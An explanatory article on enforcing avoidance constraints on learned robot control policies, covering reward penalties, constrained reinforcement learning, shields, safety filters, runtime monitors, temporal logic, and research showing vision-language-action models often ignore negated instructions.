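# Enforcing safety constraints on learned robot control policies with planners, shields and runtime monitors

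## What are the parts of a robot control stack, and where can a rule be enforced?

A robot control policy is a function that maps what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, to its next action. Engineers used to write these functions by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network instead, either by trial and error or from recordings of people operating the robot. The network can be very good at its task and still drive into places, touch objects or do things that its operators have forbidden. An *avoidance constraint* is a rule that certain states, contacts or acts must never occur, whatever the task. To enforce one on a learned policy, engineers add other components around the network so that the rule holds even when the network's own output would break it.

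A delivery robot in a warehouse has to carry a box to a shelf and stay off a patch of spilled water on the direct route. This is a *reach-avoid* task, which means the robot must reach a goal set without ever entering a forbidden set on the way.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of the robot's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* $s$ describes everything relevant at one instant: the robot's position and speed, the box, where the water is. An *action* $a$ is something the robot can do next, for instance a velocity command. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and it depends only on the current state and action, not on the route by which the robot arrived. After each step comes a *reward* $r$, a number such as 1 at the shelf and 0 elsewhere. A *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that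 lie further ahead, and the *return* is the discounted sum over one *rollout*, a complete run from a starting state to the end of the episode:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the policy acts 50 times a second, 100 steps take two seconds.

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, defines the MDP without a reward and adds the reward afterwards. He also adds labels, which are facts such as "wet" that are true in some states and false in others. Training optimises the reward, while an avoidance constraint refers to the labels, and the two have no mathematical connection unless an engineer adds one.

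Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return by letting the robot act, usually in simulation, and adjusting the policy towards whatever earned more. Imitation learning needs no reward. Developers record demonstrations, which pair each observation with the action a human operator took, and fit the policy to them. For a policy that also takes a written instruction $\ell$, *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the imitation objective as

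$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell_t)\right],$$

which makes the demonstrated actions over the next $H$ steps as probable as possible, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction. Nothing in that expression marks any state as bad. If the demonstrators never met a wet floor, the policy has no data about one.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this instruction-following type that takes camera images and a sentence as input and outputs robot actions. Developers train most VLAs mainly by imitation. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default and report that reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. In one of their cases, which covered laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly,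 reinforcement learning more than doubled throughput on the hardest task and roughly halved the failure rate. Still, a result about a reward-trained walking policy does not automatically carry over to a VLA, or vice versa.

### From the instruction to the motors

Real robots usually run a stack of layers rather than a single policy, with slow layers setting targets for faster ones. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical stack for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that walks to goals and pushes obstacles out of the way in the paper's experiments. The table lists the layers used when it walks. The last column is calculated for a robot moving at one metre per second.

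| Layer | What it outputs | Rate | Travel between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as task planner | Next skill, object and target position | about 1 Hz | 1 m |
| Motion planner | Velocity command | 10 Hz | 10 cm |
| Learned walking policy | Desired joint angles | 50 Hz | 2 cm |
| Joint controller | Motor torques | 200 Hz | 5 mm |

A *skill*, or option, is a low-level policy with a start condition and a stop condition, which a planner can call as a single step. The skills in this system are "navigate" and "push". Jetti and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, including the 10 Hz planner inside the navigation skill, where many other stacks use a search algorithm. But they trained the language model on about 8,000 example trajectories from a 2D simulation, which is closer to imitation learning.

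The 1 Hz figure is the language model's computing speed, but the model runs only once each time a skill finishes. If the water spills while the delivery robot is halfway to the shelf, a task planner of this design will not take the spill into account until the robot finishes walking there.

VLAs combine the middle layers of the stack into one model, and their rates vary a lot. Kadam and Parsa list 1 to 3 Hz for RT-2, the first VLA. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA's humanoid model, they list 10 Hz for the vision-language part and 120 Hz for the actions. For Gemini Robotics, they list an effective 50 Hz with an end-to-end delay of about 250 milliseconds. With that delay, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres before the newest image has any effect. Large models reach the higher rates by predicting a chunk of future actions at once. GR00T N1 predicts 16 at a time, which last about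 0.13 seconds at 120 Hz. During that time the robot executes commands computed from an old image. A safety check that runs only when the chunk is computed will miss anything that changes afterwards, so the system should check each command as it is sent to the motors.

### Four ways to express the rule

An operator who wants the robot to stay off a wet patch can include the rule in the instruction, such as "Bring the box to the shelf and stay off the wet floor." The network receives this instruction as an input, so whether the robot takes a detour depends on how training taught the network to respond to such instructions.

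An engineer training by reinforcement learning can put the rule in the reward, say by subtracting 5 for every step on the patch. The policy with the highest return may still cross the patch if a detour would reduce the return by more than the penalty does, and an imperfectly trained network may cross even when the detour has the higher return. Imitation learning has no reward to subtract from, so the nearest equivalent is to choose demonstrations in which the operator walks around puddles.

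The third way is a constraint during training. The engineer defines a second signal, a cost $C$, and looks for the policy that maximises expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Let $C$ be 1 for any rollout that touches the patch and 0 otherwise, and set the budget $d$ to 0.01. A policy that goes through the water once in every hundred deliveries satisfies the constraint exactly, because the constraint limits only the average of $C$ under training conditions.

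The fourth way is a check outside the policy that inspects each proposed action before the robot carries it out and can refuse it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) divide safe reinforcement learning into the last three of these ways: shaping the reward, adding a cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. They write that penalties do not guarantee safety, because the action a trained agent has learned to rate as best may still be unsafe.

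Only a check outside the policy enforces a rule. Instructions, penalties and training constraints influence the policy, but its output still goes to the motors unchecked. A check on the output does not depend on what the policy has learned. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls this property policy-agnostic, so the same check can in principle be applied to a walking policy trained with rewards or to a VLA trained by imitation.

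The check does depend on other things, above all on where it gets its information about the world. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception system had misclassified the situation, and the planner started a pull-over manoeuvre when the car should have stayed where it was. A safety check that used the same perception system could have approved the manoeuvre. Similarly, if a faulty puddle detector reports a dry floor, the check will let the delivery robot through.

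### Planners, shields, filters and monitors

Four kinds of component recur in the literature, and they attach to the stack at different heights.

- A planner chooses the subgoals or skills that the policy then carries out. It sits above the policy, at roughly 1 to 10 Hz, and keeps the robot dry by never choosing a subgoal whose route crosses the patch.
- A shield checks each proposed action against a formal safety rule and blocks, replaces or reweights those that could lead to a violation. It sits directly at the policy, either in front of it as a list of permitted actions or behind it as a gate on the action chosen.
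- A safety filter is the counterpart for continuous motion, and changes a command as little as is needed to keep the robot in a *safe set*, meaning the states from which some available control can keep it out of the forbidden set from then on. It sits between the policy and the joint controller, so in the quadruped's stack it would have to keep up with 50 commands a second.
- A runtime monitor watches execution and raises an alarm, without itself choosing the action. It sits beside the stack, and it prevents nothing until someone connects the alarm to a response, often a *backup policy*: a simple, trusted controller, such as braking, that takes over.

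*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the two positions for a shield as preemptive and post-posed shielding. Other papers use terms more loosely. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisted motor racing, defines a safety filter as any supervisory scheme that monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary, a definition that would also cover most shields.

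A component's level in the control stack limits what it can guarantee. In the hardware trials by Jetti and colleagues, the language model picked the right sequence of skills in 44 of 45 runs, but the robot completed only 34. In one scenario, the sequence was right in all five runs, but in two of them the pushing policy drove the robot outside the room's boundary. Checking the order of skills could not have caught this, because the violation happened within a skill. A filter that works only on the next command has the opposite weakness. It can stop the delivery robot at the edge of the water and hold it there indefinitely, because finding a way round is the planner's job. These weaknesses are a good reason to enforce rules at both levels.

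### Writing the rule down exactly

A component can only check a rule that somebody has stated precisely. The most common notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules over time. Its formulas combine the labels introduced above with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and a few operators about order:

- *Always*, written $\mathsf{G}$. The rule $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet}$ requires that the robot is never on the wet patch.
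- *Eventually*, written $\mathsf{F}$. The rule $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{shelf}$ requires that the robot gets to the shelf at some point.
- *Until*, written $\mathsf{U}$. The rule $\neg\textit{aisle}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{dry}$ requires that the robot keeps out of the aisle until the floor is dry.

In the standard definition, which Shao gives, "until" also requires the second condition to eventually become true. If the floor never dries, the third rule fails even if the robot waits outside the aisle the whole time.

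The reach-avoid task $\neg\textit{wet}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{shelf}$ forbids the water only until the robot reaches the shelf, so a robot that delivers the box and then drives home through the puddle still satisfies it. The avoidance constraint $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet}$ covers the trip home as well. Combining it with the requirement to reach the shelf gives $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{shelf}$. Standard LTL is defined over infinite sequences of states. Its variant LTLf uses the same operators over finite sequences, which suits a rollout that ends.

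That last formula combines two kinds of rule. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet}$ is a *safety* rule, which requires that something bad never happens. If the robot breaks it, the violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing that follows can repair it. $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{shelf}$ is a *liveness* rule, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of an endless run can show that the robot has broken it, because the robot might still reach the shelf later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety rule. Könighofer and colleagues correctly count "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, since the UAV has definitely broken the rule if it hasn't arrived after 30 minutes.

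Shields and safety filters mostly enforce safety rules, such as $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet}$. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies this rule, so the number of violations means little without the number of completed deliveries.

### How strong is the guarantee?

A *worst-case* guarantee holds for everything the environment could do. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone in a south-west wind, where a command to fly north sometimes carries it north-east into a building. Under a worst-case guarantee, the command is unsafe if a gust could make a collision unavoidable, however unlikely the gust is. A *probabilistic* guarantee permits the command as long as the chance of a collision stays below some threshold. This is often the only workable choice, because a robot that must rule out every possible slip may have no permitted action left.

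A low risk threshold for each action can still allow a high risk over a whole shift. Suppose a check allows any action whose chance of putting the delivery robot in the water is at most one in a million. At 50 actions a second, an eight-hour shift contains 1.44 million actions. If each carried the full permitted risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation during the shift would be about $1 - e^{-1.44}$, or 76 percent. Probabilistic guarantees therefore usually cover a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

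Sometimes a check must also take the agent's earlier actions into account. Könighofer and colleagues describe a run of four steps in which the agent may take a risky action, with a 0.1 chance of disaster, or a harmless one, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. One risky action is acceptable, but a second would bring the risk to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Heck and colleagues point out that the standard probabilistic shields, which evaluate each action using only the current state, do not guarantee the bound for the whole run.

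Both kinds of guarantee depend on a model of the environment. "Worst case" means the worst that the model permits, and a probability is only as accurate as the transition function used to calculate it. If the warehouse map is missing a second puddle, a shield with an absolute guarantee will not stop the robot from driving through it.

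## Why can a reward-trained policy enter a region it should avoid?

Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that enters a forbidden region even when training succeeds. If driving through the region has a higher return than driving around it, the optimal policy drives through it.

### When crossing the water is optimal

Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 at the shelf and nothing elsewhere, with a discount of 0.99. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses the wet patch at step 5, where the engineer subtracts a penalty $p$. The detour takes 16 steps and stays dry. The two returns are

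$$R_{\text{direct}} = 0.99^{10} - 0.99^{5}\,p, \qquad R_{\text{detour}} = 0.99^{16}.$$

Comparing them and dividing by $0.99^5$, crossing pays whenever

$$p < 0.99^{5} - 0.99^{11} \approx 0.056.$$

With a penalty of 0.05, the optimal policy crosses on every delivery, and longer training only makes the robot do so more reliably. The threshold also depends on the other rewards. If the engineer raises the reward at the shelf to 100, the threshold rises to about 5.6, and a penalty of 5 no longer keeps the robot dry.

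Penalizing each time step can have the same effect. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where an agent loses 1 point per step until the episode ends. The goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. If the step into the unsafe state also loses 1 point, the optimal policy goes straight there, because it loses 1 point in total instead of 2. The goal becomes the better choice only if the penalty for that step exceeds 2 points.

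### Why not make the penalty enormous?

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in deterministic systems there is always a finite penalty that makes optimal controllers avoid failure wherever it is avoidable, and that any larger penalty also works. In the warehouse, any penalty above $0.99^5$, about 0.95, makes crossing worse than standing still, so no optimal policy crosses, however long the detour is. But engineers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, because it depends on the dynamics, the rewards and the discount together.

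Discounting gives distant failures less weight in the return that the policy is trained to maximize. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an unsafe action leads to the trap within $H$ steps, then any $C > 1/\gamma^{H} - 1$ makes the unsafe action worse than a safe one. With a discount of 0.99, this threshold is about 0.11 when the trap is up to 10 steps away and 1.7 when it is up to 100 steps away.

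Chance changes the picture. Suppose every route now carries a 5 percent chance of slipping onto the patch at step 5, after which the robot can still carry on to the shelf and collect its reward. The shortest route still takes 10 steps. The expected return of setting out is $0.99^{10} - 0.05 \times 0.99^{5}\,p$, which is negative once

$$p > \frac{0.99^{5}}{0.05} \approx 19.$$

Standing still has a return of 0. With a penalty of 20, the optimal policy never leaves the charging station.

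Nangue Tasse and colleagues study tasks in which standing still is not an option, because the agent must end up either at a goal or in an unsafe state. For these they derive the penalty beyond which every optimal policy minimises the chance of ending up unsafe:

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

$D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. $C$ now measures control, and it is small when switching from one policy to another barely changes the probability of ending safely. In the two-step example, rewards run from −1 to 0, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, which gives the threshold of 2 found above. If randomness reduced $C$ to 0.1, the threshold would be 20. Even with a penalty above the threshold, the agent will sometimes end up in the unsafe state, because the best policy can only make that as rare as the environment permits. Large penalties also slow learning. In a small grid world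 with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that training took longer to converge as the penalty grew.

### Budgets for violations

Training under a cost budget means solving a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the goal is to maximise the expected return $J_R$ while keeping the expected total cost of an episode, $J_C$, within the budget $d$. A budget of 0.01 allows, on average, ten wet deliveries in a thousand. Without a penalty in the reward, each crossing raises the return by $0.99^{10} - 0.99^{16}$, or about 0.053, so the optimal policy uses the whole budget by taking the direct route at random in exactly 1 percent of deliveries.

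Engineers often solve such problems with the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the constraint back into a penalty but lets training set its size:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". In the warehouse, the optimal policy switches at $\lambda = 0.053$. It always crosses when $\lambda$ is just below this value and never crosses when $\lambda$ is just above it, so $\lambda$ can keep moving back and forth across the value while the robot alternates between constant violations and none.

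Neural networks change more gradually than that, but Lagrangian training is known to oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the multiplier's delayed response, which makes the penalty first too weak and then too strong. It proposes adding a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation immediately.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the Lagrangian method, when used with a neural network, does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the budget. They tested algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that assign a cost to each step in violation, with a budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, the three algorithms with the highest returns had mean costs of 47 to 52, about twice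 the budget. A fourth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), met the budget with a mean of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the other three. Across three navigation tasks and five algorithms, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Tightening the constraint on PointGoal1 made the return collapse before the worst episodes came within budget. In simulated running with a speed limit, however, several methods kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget without giving up much return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works only where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. They can't separate that explanation from the type of task, because at least one method controlled the worst episodes on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation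 task. Still, navigating around hazards is much closer to the avoidance constraints discussed here than keeping to a speed limit is.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, trained ten existing algorithms with the budget set to zero and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO. At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fixed share of the achievable cost reduction and leaves the rest of the update free to improve the reward. The table gives results for seven of the eleven algorithms on a task in which a simulated robot moves to goals among many hazards.

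| Algorithm | Episodes without any violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 |

The safest policies earned negative rewards, and the most productive one broke the rule in 85 percent of episodes. When the budget allows no violations, the multiplier in a Lagrangian method can only rise, so the outcome depends heavily on its starting value. Raising the budget to 15 did not help. On the easier tasks, the existing algorithms committed more violations, in line with the higher budget, and gained little reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards at deployment.

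### What training does not reach

Even with a well-chosen objective, a robot trained by reinforcement learning learns to avoid water by driving into it. Guarantees for constrained training usually bound the total violation over many episodes, and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its bounds do not imply safety in each episode during learning. Under one common way of counting, an unusually safe episode offsets an unsafe one, so the total can be zero while the number of violations grows steadily.

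Some methods deliberately allow such experience. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses Constraints as Terminations, in which a violation forfeits all later reward with probability $q$. Setting $q$ to 1 makes the constraint hard, while a lower value lets the agent recover from a mistake and learn how to satisfy the constraint. But if $q$ is too low, the problem of the small penalty returns. For the delivery robot, crossing would be worth $(1-q) \times 0.99^{10}$, which is more than the detour is worth whenever $q$ is below $1 - 0.99^{6}$, or about 5.9 percent.

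The finished policy's behavior matters most, because violations in a simulator hurt nobody and a shield can block many of them even during training. A neural network only approximates the optimal policy, and training provides less information about violations as they become rarer. If a policy breaks the rule in one episode out of a hundred and each update uses 20 episodes, 82 percent of updates contain no violation.

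A large penalty for unsafe steps does not necessarily keep a policy out of a forbidden region. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) tested an existing method on a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged walker. The method trains a separate policy for each subgoal and penalizes each unsafe step by 1,000. It succeeded in 76 to 100 percent of runs on tasks with two subgoals and no forbidden region, but in only 0 to 15 percent on tasks that included a safety rule.

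ACQL, the method developed by Manganaris and colleagues, succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of runs on the safety tasks. It trains one network to predict whether the worst moment still to come will be safe, then picks the most rewarding action among those predicted to be safe. When they replaced that prediction with the usual discounted sum of future costs, average success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4 to 4.6 percent. The sum is harder to learn, and it grows with each further violation, even though a single entry into the forbidden region already breaks an avoidance constraint.

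A policy may also meet states unlike any in training, and the network still outputs some action in them. Suppose the water was always in aisle 3 during training. A policy that avoids aisle 3 earns the same return as one that avoids water, and the two behave differently only when the water is somewhere else. Researchers discussed this problem around 2022 as *goal misgeneralisation*. In the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

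### Putting a logical rule into the training objective

Another approach is to train on the rule itself instead of a hand-chosen penalty. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) did this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed record of earlier runs. Their policies are transformers, networks that here predict the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards.

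They first write the rule in LTLf, for example $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{bomb}$, and compile it into an automaton that reads a run step by step and accepts it only if it obeys the rule. During training they sample complete runs from the model and pass them through a differentiable version of the automaton. This yields an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability that the model's runs obey the rule. The training loss is then

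$$L = \alpha\,(-\log \hat P) + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{data}},$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ measures how well the model predicts the recorded runs and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the rule.

The test environment was a grid with walls, bombs and goals. A Decision Transformer, which generates actions to match a desired return, hit a bomb in every run when trained without the rule. Adding the rule to training with a weight of up to 0.4 made no difference. At 0.6, the policy stopped hitting bombs but never reached a goal. At 0.8, it avoided every bomb and always reached a goal.

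A Trajectory Transformer, which models the whole sequence, improved much less. The best weight reduced bomb hits from 65 to 47 percent of runs, and fewer than 3 percent of runs reached a goal. When the rule also required reaching a goal, the share of runs that satisfied it rose from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, while bomb hits stayed at 65 percent. Ansarifard and colleagues don't explain why the two architectures differ. The perfect score comes from a single small map with three training runs per setting, so it is weak evidence about other maps. The rule is still one weighted term in a loss, so it can make violations rarer but can't rule them out.

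### When the policy never receives the rule

The methods above include the rule somewhere in training, but in a layered control stack it may be missing altogether. Many planners direct a *goal-conditioned* policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which chooses an action $a$ based on the current state $s$ and a subgoal $g$, and has learned to reach whatever subgoal it receives. Suppose the planner's map marks the wet patch as forbidden, and the planner sends the subgoal "shelf". The policy's action depends only on $s$ and $g$. Moving or deleting the forbidden zone on the map changes neither, so the action stays the same.

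A camera that shows water on the floor would change the policy's input $s$, but this helps only if the policy was trained to treat wet and dry floors differently. A reward for reaching subgoals quickly does not penalize crossing a wet floor. The planner can approve the destination, but the policy chooses the path to it. A more accurate map or a more careful planner changes that path only if it changes what the planner sends to the policy.

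Penalizing one region during training fixes the problem only for that region. Manganaris and colleagues note that many earlier systems of this kind need a separate goal-conditioned policy for every safety constraint, except for some restricted types of constraint. If the rules change from day to day, the policy needs the avoid set $B$ as an additional input, $\pi(a \mid s, g, B)$, and training data in which $B$ affects which action is right. The planner also needs a way to pass $B$ to the policy. VLAs can receive a prohibition as a sentence, but they raise other difficulties.

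Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, built a policy of this form, called RADT. It is also offline reinforcement learning, but it uses no reward or cost, and the network learns to predict recorded actions, much as in imitation learning. For a simulated robot arm, they recorded two million time steps of random movement. They then relabelled each run, treating its last state as the intended goal and adding boxes to the workspace after the fact. If the run happened to miss the boxes, they labelled it a success at avoiding them. They also made a copy of the run that differed only in having different boxes and the opposite label. At test time, the policy receives a new goal, new boxes and the label for success.

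The arm could pass through the boxes, so only the policy kept it out of them. With boxes of the size used in training, the arm reached the goal in 98.9 percent of episodes and spent 4.9 percent of its time steps inside the box. Li and Zitnik then trained the policy without the box as an input, which reproduces the missing constraint almost exactly. The share of time steps inside the box rose to 61.9 percent, but the arm still reached the goal in 90 percent of episodes, so an operator who looked only at completed tasks would hardly have noticed the difference.

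But giving the policy the region as an input did not make avoidance reliable. With boxes of the training size, a competing Lagrangian method avoided the box better than RADT, spending 1.1 percent of time steps inside it, though it reached the goal slightly less often. When Li and Zitnik made the box 1.5 times as wide as any in training, RADT's time inside rose to 40.9 percent. The Lagrangian method, which they retrained for the wider box, spent 45.7 percent of time steps inside.

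These shares of time also understate how many episodes include a violation. In a maze with one avoid-region, the agent spent 1.5 percent of its time steps inside the region. When Li and Zitnik ended each episode at the first entry and counted it as a failure, 10 percent of episodes failed. With seven regions, more than in training, the agent spent 13 percent of its time steps inside them, and 59 percent of episodes failed.

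## Do robot policies obey when told in words what not to do?

An operator can give a VLA a new prohibition in words without retraining it. But in experiments published in 2026, VLAs trained only on positively worded instructions mostly did what they were told not to do. These robot-arm policies learned mainly by imitation, from demonstrations with captions such as "put the bowl on the stove".

### A forbidden task, completed anyway

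Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on LIBERO-Goal, a simulated set of ten tabletop tasks. All ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction specifies which one the robot should do. At every step, the researchers checked whether the robot had met any of the ten goals, so they could see what it did as well as whether it failed. They counted a rollout that reached no goal as a stall.

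With plain instructions, OpenVLA completed 78 percent of 352 rollouts. With a prohibition such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", it completed the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts, or 79 percent, and stalled in the other 25. These stalls look like ordinary failures rather than obedience, because the robot also stalled in 22 percent of the rollouts with plain instructions. In 92 cases with matching tasks and starting positions, the prohibition lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 points lower to 3 points higher, so a small effect is possible.

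The wording of the prohibition may matter a little. OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 54 of 60 rollouts when the instruction used "not" or "do not", and in 41 of 60 when it used "don't", "never" or "you must not". These groups are small and the tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap may not be due to the wording.

Srivastava and Aqlan investigated what happens to the "not" by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations and predicts which task the robot will carry out. On images from a given task X, the probe gave X a probability of at least 0.73 whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". An instruction for a different task lowered that probability to 0.05 or less. The internal goal therefore depends on which task the instruction names and hardly at all on whether it forbids that task. The word does reach the network, though, because a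 second classifier could distinguish "not" from a neutral insertion of the same length with perfect accuracy at layer 4 and 76 percent accuracy at layer 28, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A simple explanation is that none of the ten instructions used to fine-tune the model contains a negation, so a policy that picks out "bowl" and "stove" and ignores the rest fits the training data just as well as one that uses the whole sentence. Srivastava and Aqlan call this goal misgeneralisation, the failure seen in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

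Correcting the robot with a new instruction during a rollout did not work well either. The robot followed the new instruction in 35 percent of 285 cases and mostly stalled in the rest.

These results come from one model in one simulated scene, and each prohibition ruled out a whole task. Srivastava and Aqlan did not test rules about *how* to do a task, such as moving the bowl without passing over the stove. Most avoidance constraints are closer to that kind of rule.

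### Anything but the knife

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built NegaBench, a simulated benchmark of instructions that combine a task with a prohibition. Its ten scenarios exclude an object, an attribute such as the colour red, an extreme such as the nearest cup, a destination, or several of these at once. The main policy was π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, which they fine-tuned only on demonstrations with positively worded instructions. It succeeded on 92.8 percent of positive instructions and 2.6 percent of negated ones. NVIDIA's GR00T succeeded on 71.1 and 1.1 percent respectively, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 68.2 and 15.4 percent.

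An episode with a negated instruction counts as a success only if the robot finishes the job and respects the exclusion. Some failures may therefore be fumbled objects rather than violations, though π0.5 rarely fumbled when making similar movements under positive instructions.

The pattern was the same on a real robot arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 91.6 percent of trials with positive instructions and 12.4 percent with negated ones. It succeeded in 17 of 50 trials when asked for a piece of tableware but not the knife, and in none of 50 when told to put a bowl, but not the stainless-steel one, in the microwave. The demonstrations for each of these tasks covered two objects, one permitted and one excluded, so choosing between them at random would have been right about half the time. The policy did worse, probably because naming the steel bowl makes the robot reach for it.

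Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar effect in *From Intention to Execution*. When they added negated mentions of irrelevant objects to the instructions for π0, the share of rollouts in which the gripper approached the correct object fell from 99 to 72 percent, and the success rate fell from 48 to 22 percent. Changing the verb, or describing the object instead of naming it, lowered performance much less.

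### Can training repair it?

Li and colleagues compared three remedies for π0.5.

| Remedy | Success, positive instructions | Success, negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| Training on negated demonstrations as well | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| NegaAlign | 92.51% | 88.45% |
| Second model rewrites the instruction | 71.58% | 55.70% |

The negated demonstrations were 800 additional recordings of the robot doing the job while respecting the exclusion. For the rewriting remedy, a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, used the camera image to rewrite the instruction as a positive command for the policy. It sometimes dropped the prohibition, for instance by shortening "place any food except the chips on the plate" to "place any food on the plate". It also rewrote instructions that needed no rewriting, which explains the lower score on positive ones. A larger model might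 well make fewer of these mistakes.

NegaAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, needs no new demonstrations. It starts from a handwritten list that links each negated instruction to positive ones the robot can already carry out. "Place any food except the chips" is linked to the fries and the hamburger as permitted tasks and to the chips as the excluded task. Training then takes a camera image from a recorded demonstration of a permitted task and proceeds as follows:

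1. The original network processes the image with the permitted instruction and again with the excluded one. The parts of the image whose internal representations differ most between the two passes are the parts where the instruction matters, usually the objects in question.
2. The network processes the same image with the negated instruction, this time with small extra layers inserted into its vision-language part.
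3. Training adjusts only the extra layers, until the representations of those image parts resemble the ones produced by the permitted instruction.

The part of the network that generates actions does not change, but it now receives roughly the same input as if the operator had asked for the fries.

Each extra layer changes the representation $h_t$ of a word in the instruction to

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + g\,\Delta h_t,$$

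where $\Delta h_t$ is a learned correction and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1. Training pushes $g$ towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for positive ones, so that ordinary instructions pass through almost unchanged. When Li and colleagues replaced the gated layers with ungated ones, success on positive instructions fell to 40.5 percent. When they left out the matching of image representations, success on negated instructions was only 21.4 percent. In π0.5 the words affect the actions mainly by changing how the network represents the image, so correcting the words alone achieves little.

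The correction also has to come early enough in the network. Placing the extra layers deep in the network reduced success on negated instructions to 62.2 percent. Srivastava and Aqlan found a similar limit in OpenVLA. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's representation at layer 8 switched the robot to another task in 12 of 18 rollouts, but adding fixed vectors at layers 12 to 20 never did.

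On the real arm, NegaAlign raised the number of successful trials with negated instructions from 31 to 222 out of 250. The robot still handed over the knife when asked, so it had not simply learned to avoid knives. The tableware instruction remained the weakest, failing in 13 of 50 trials.

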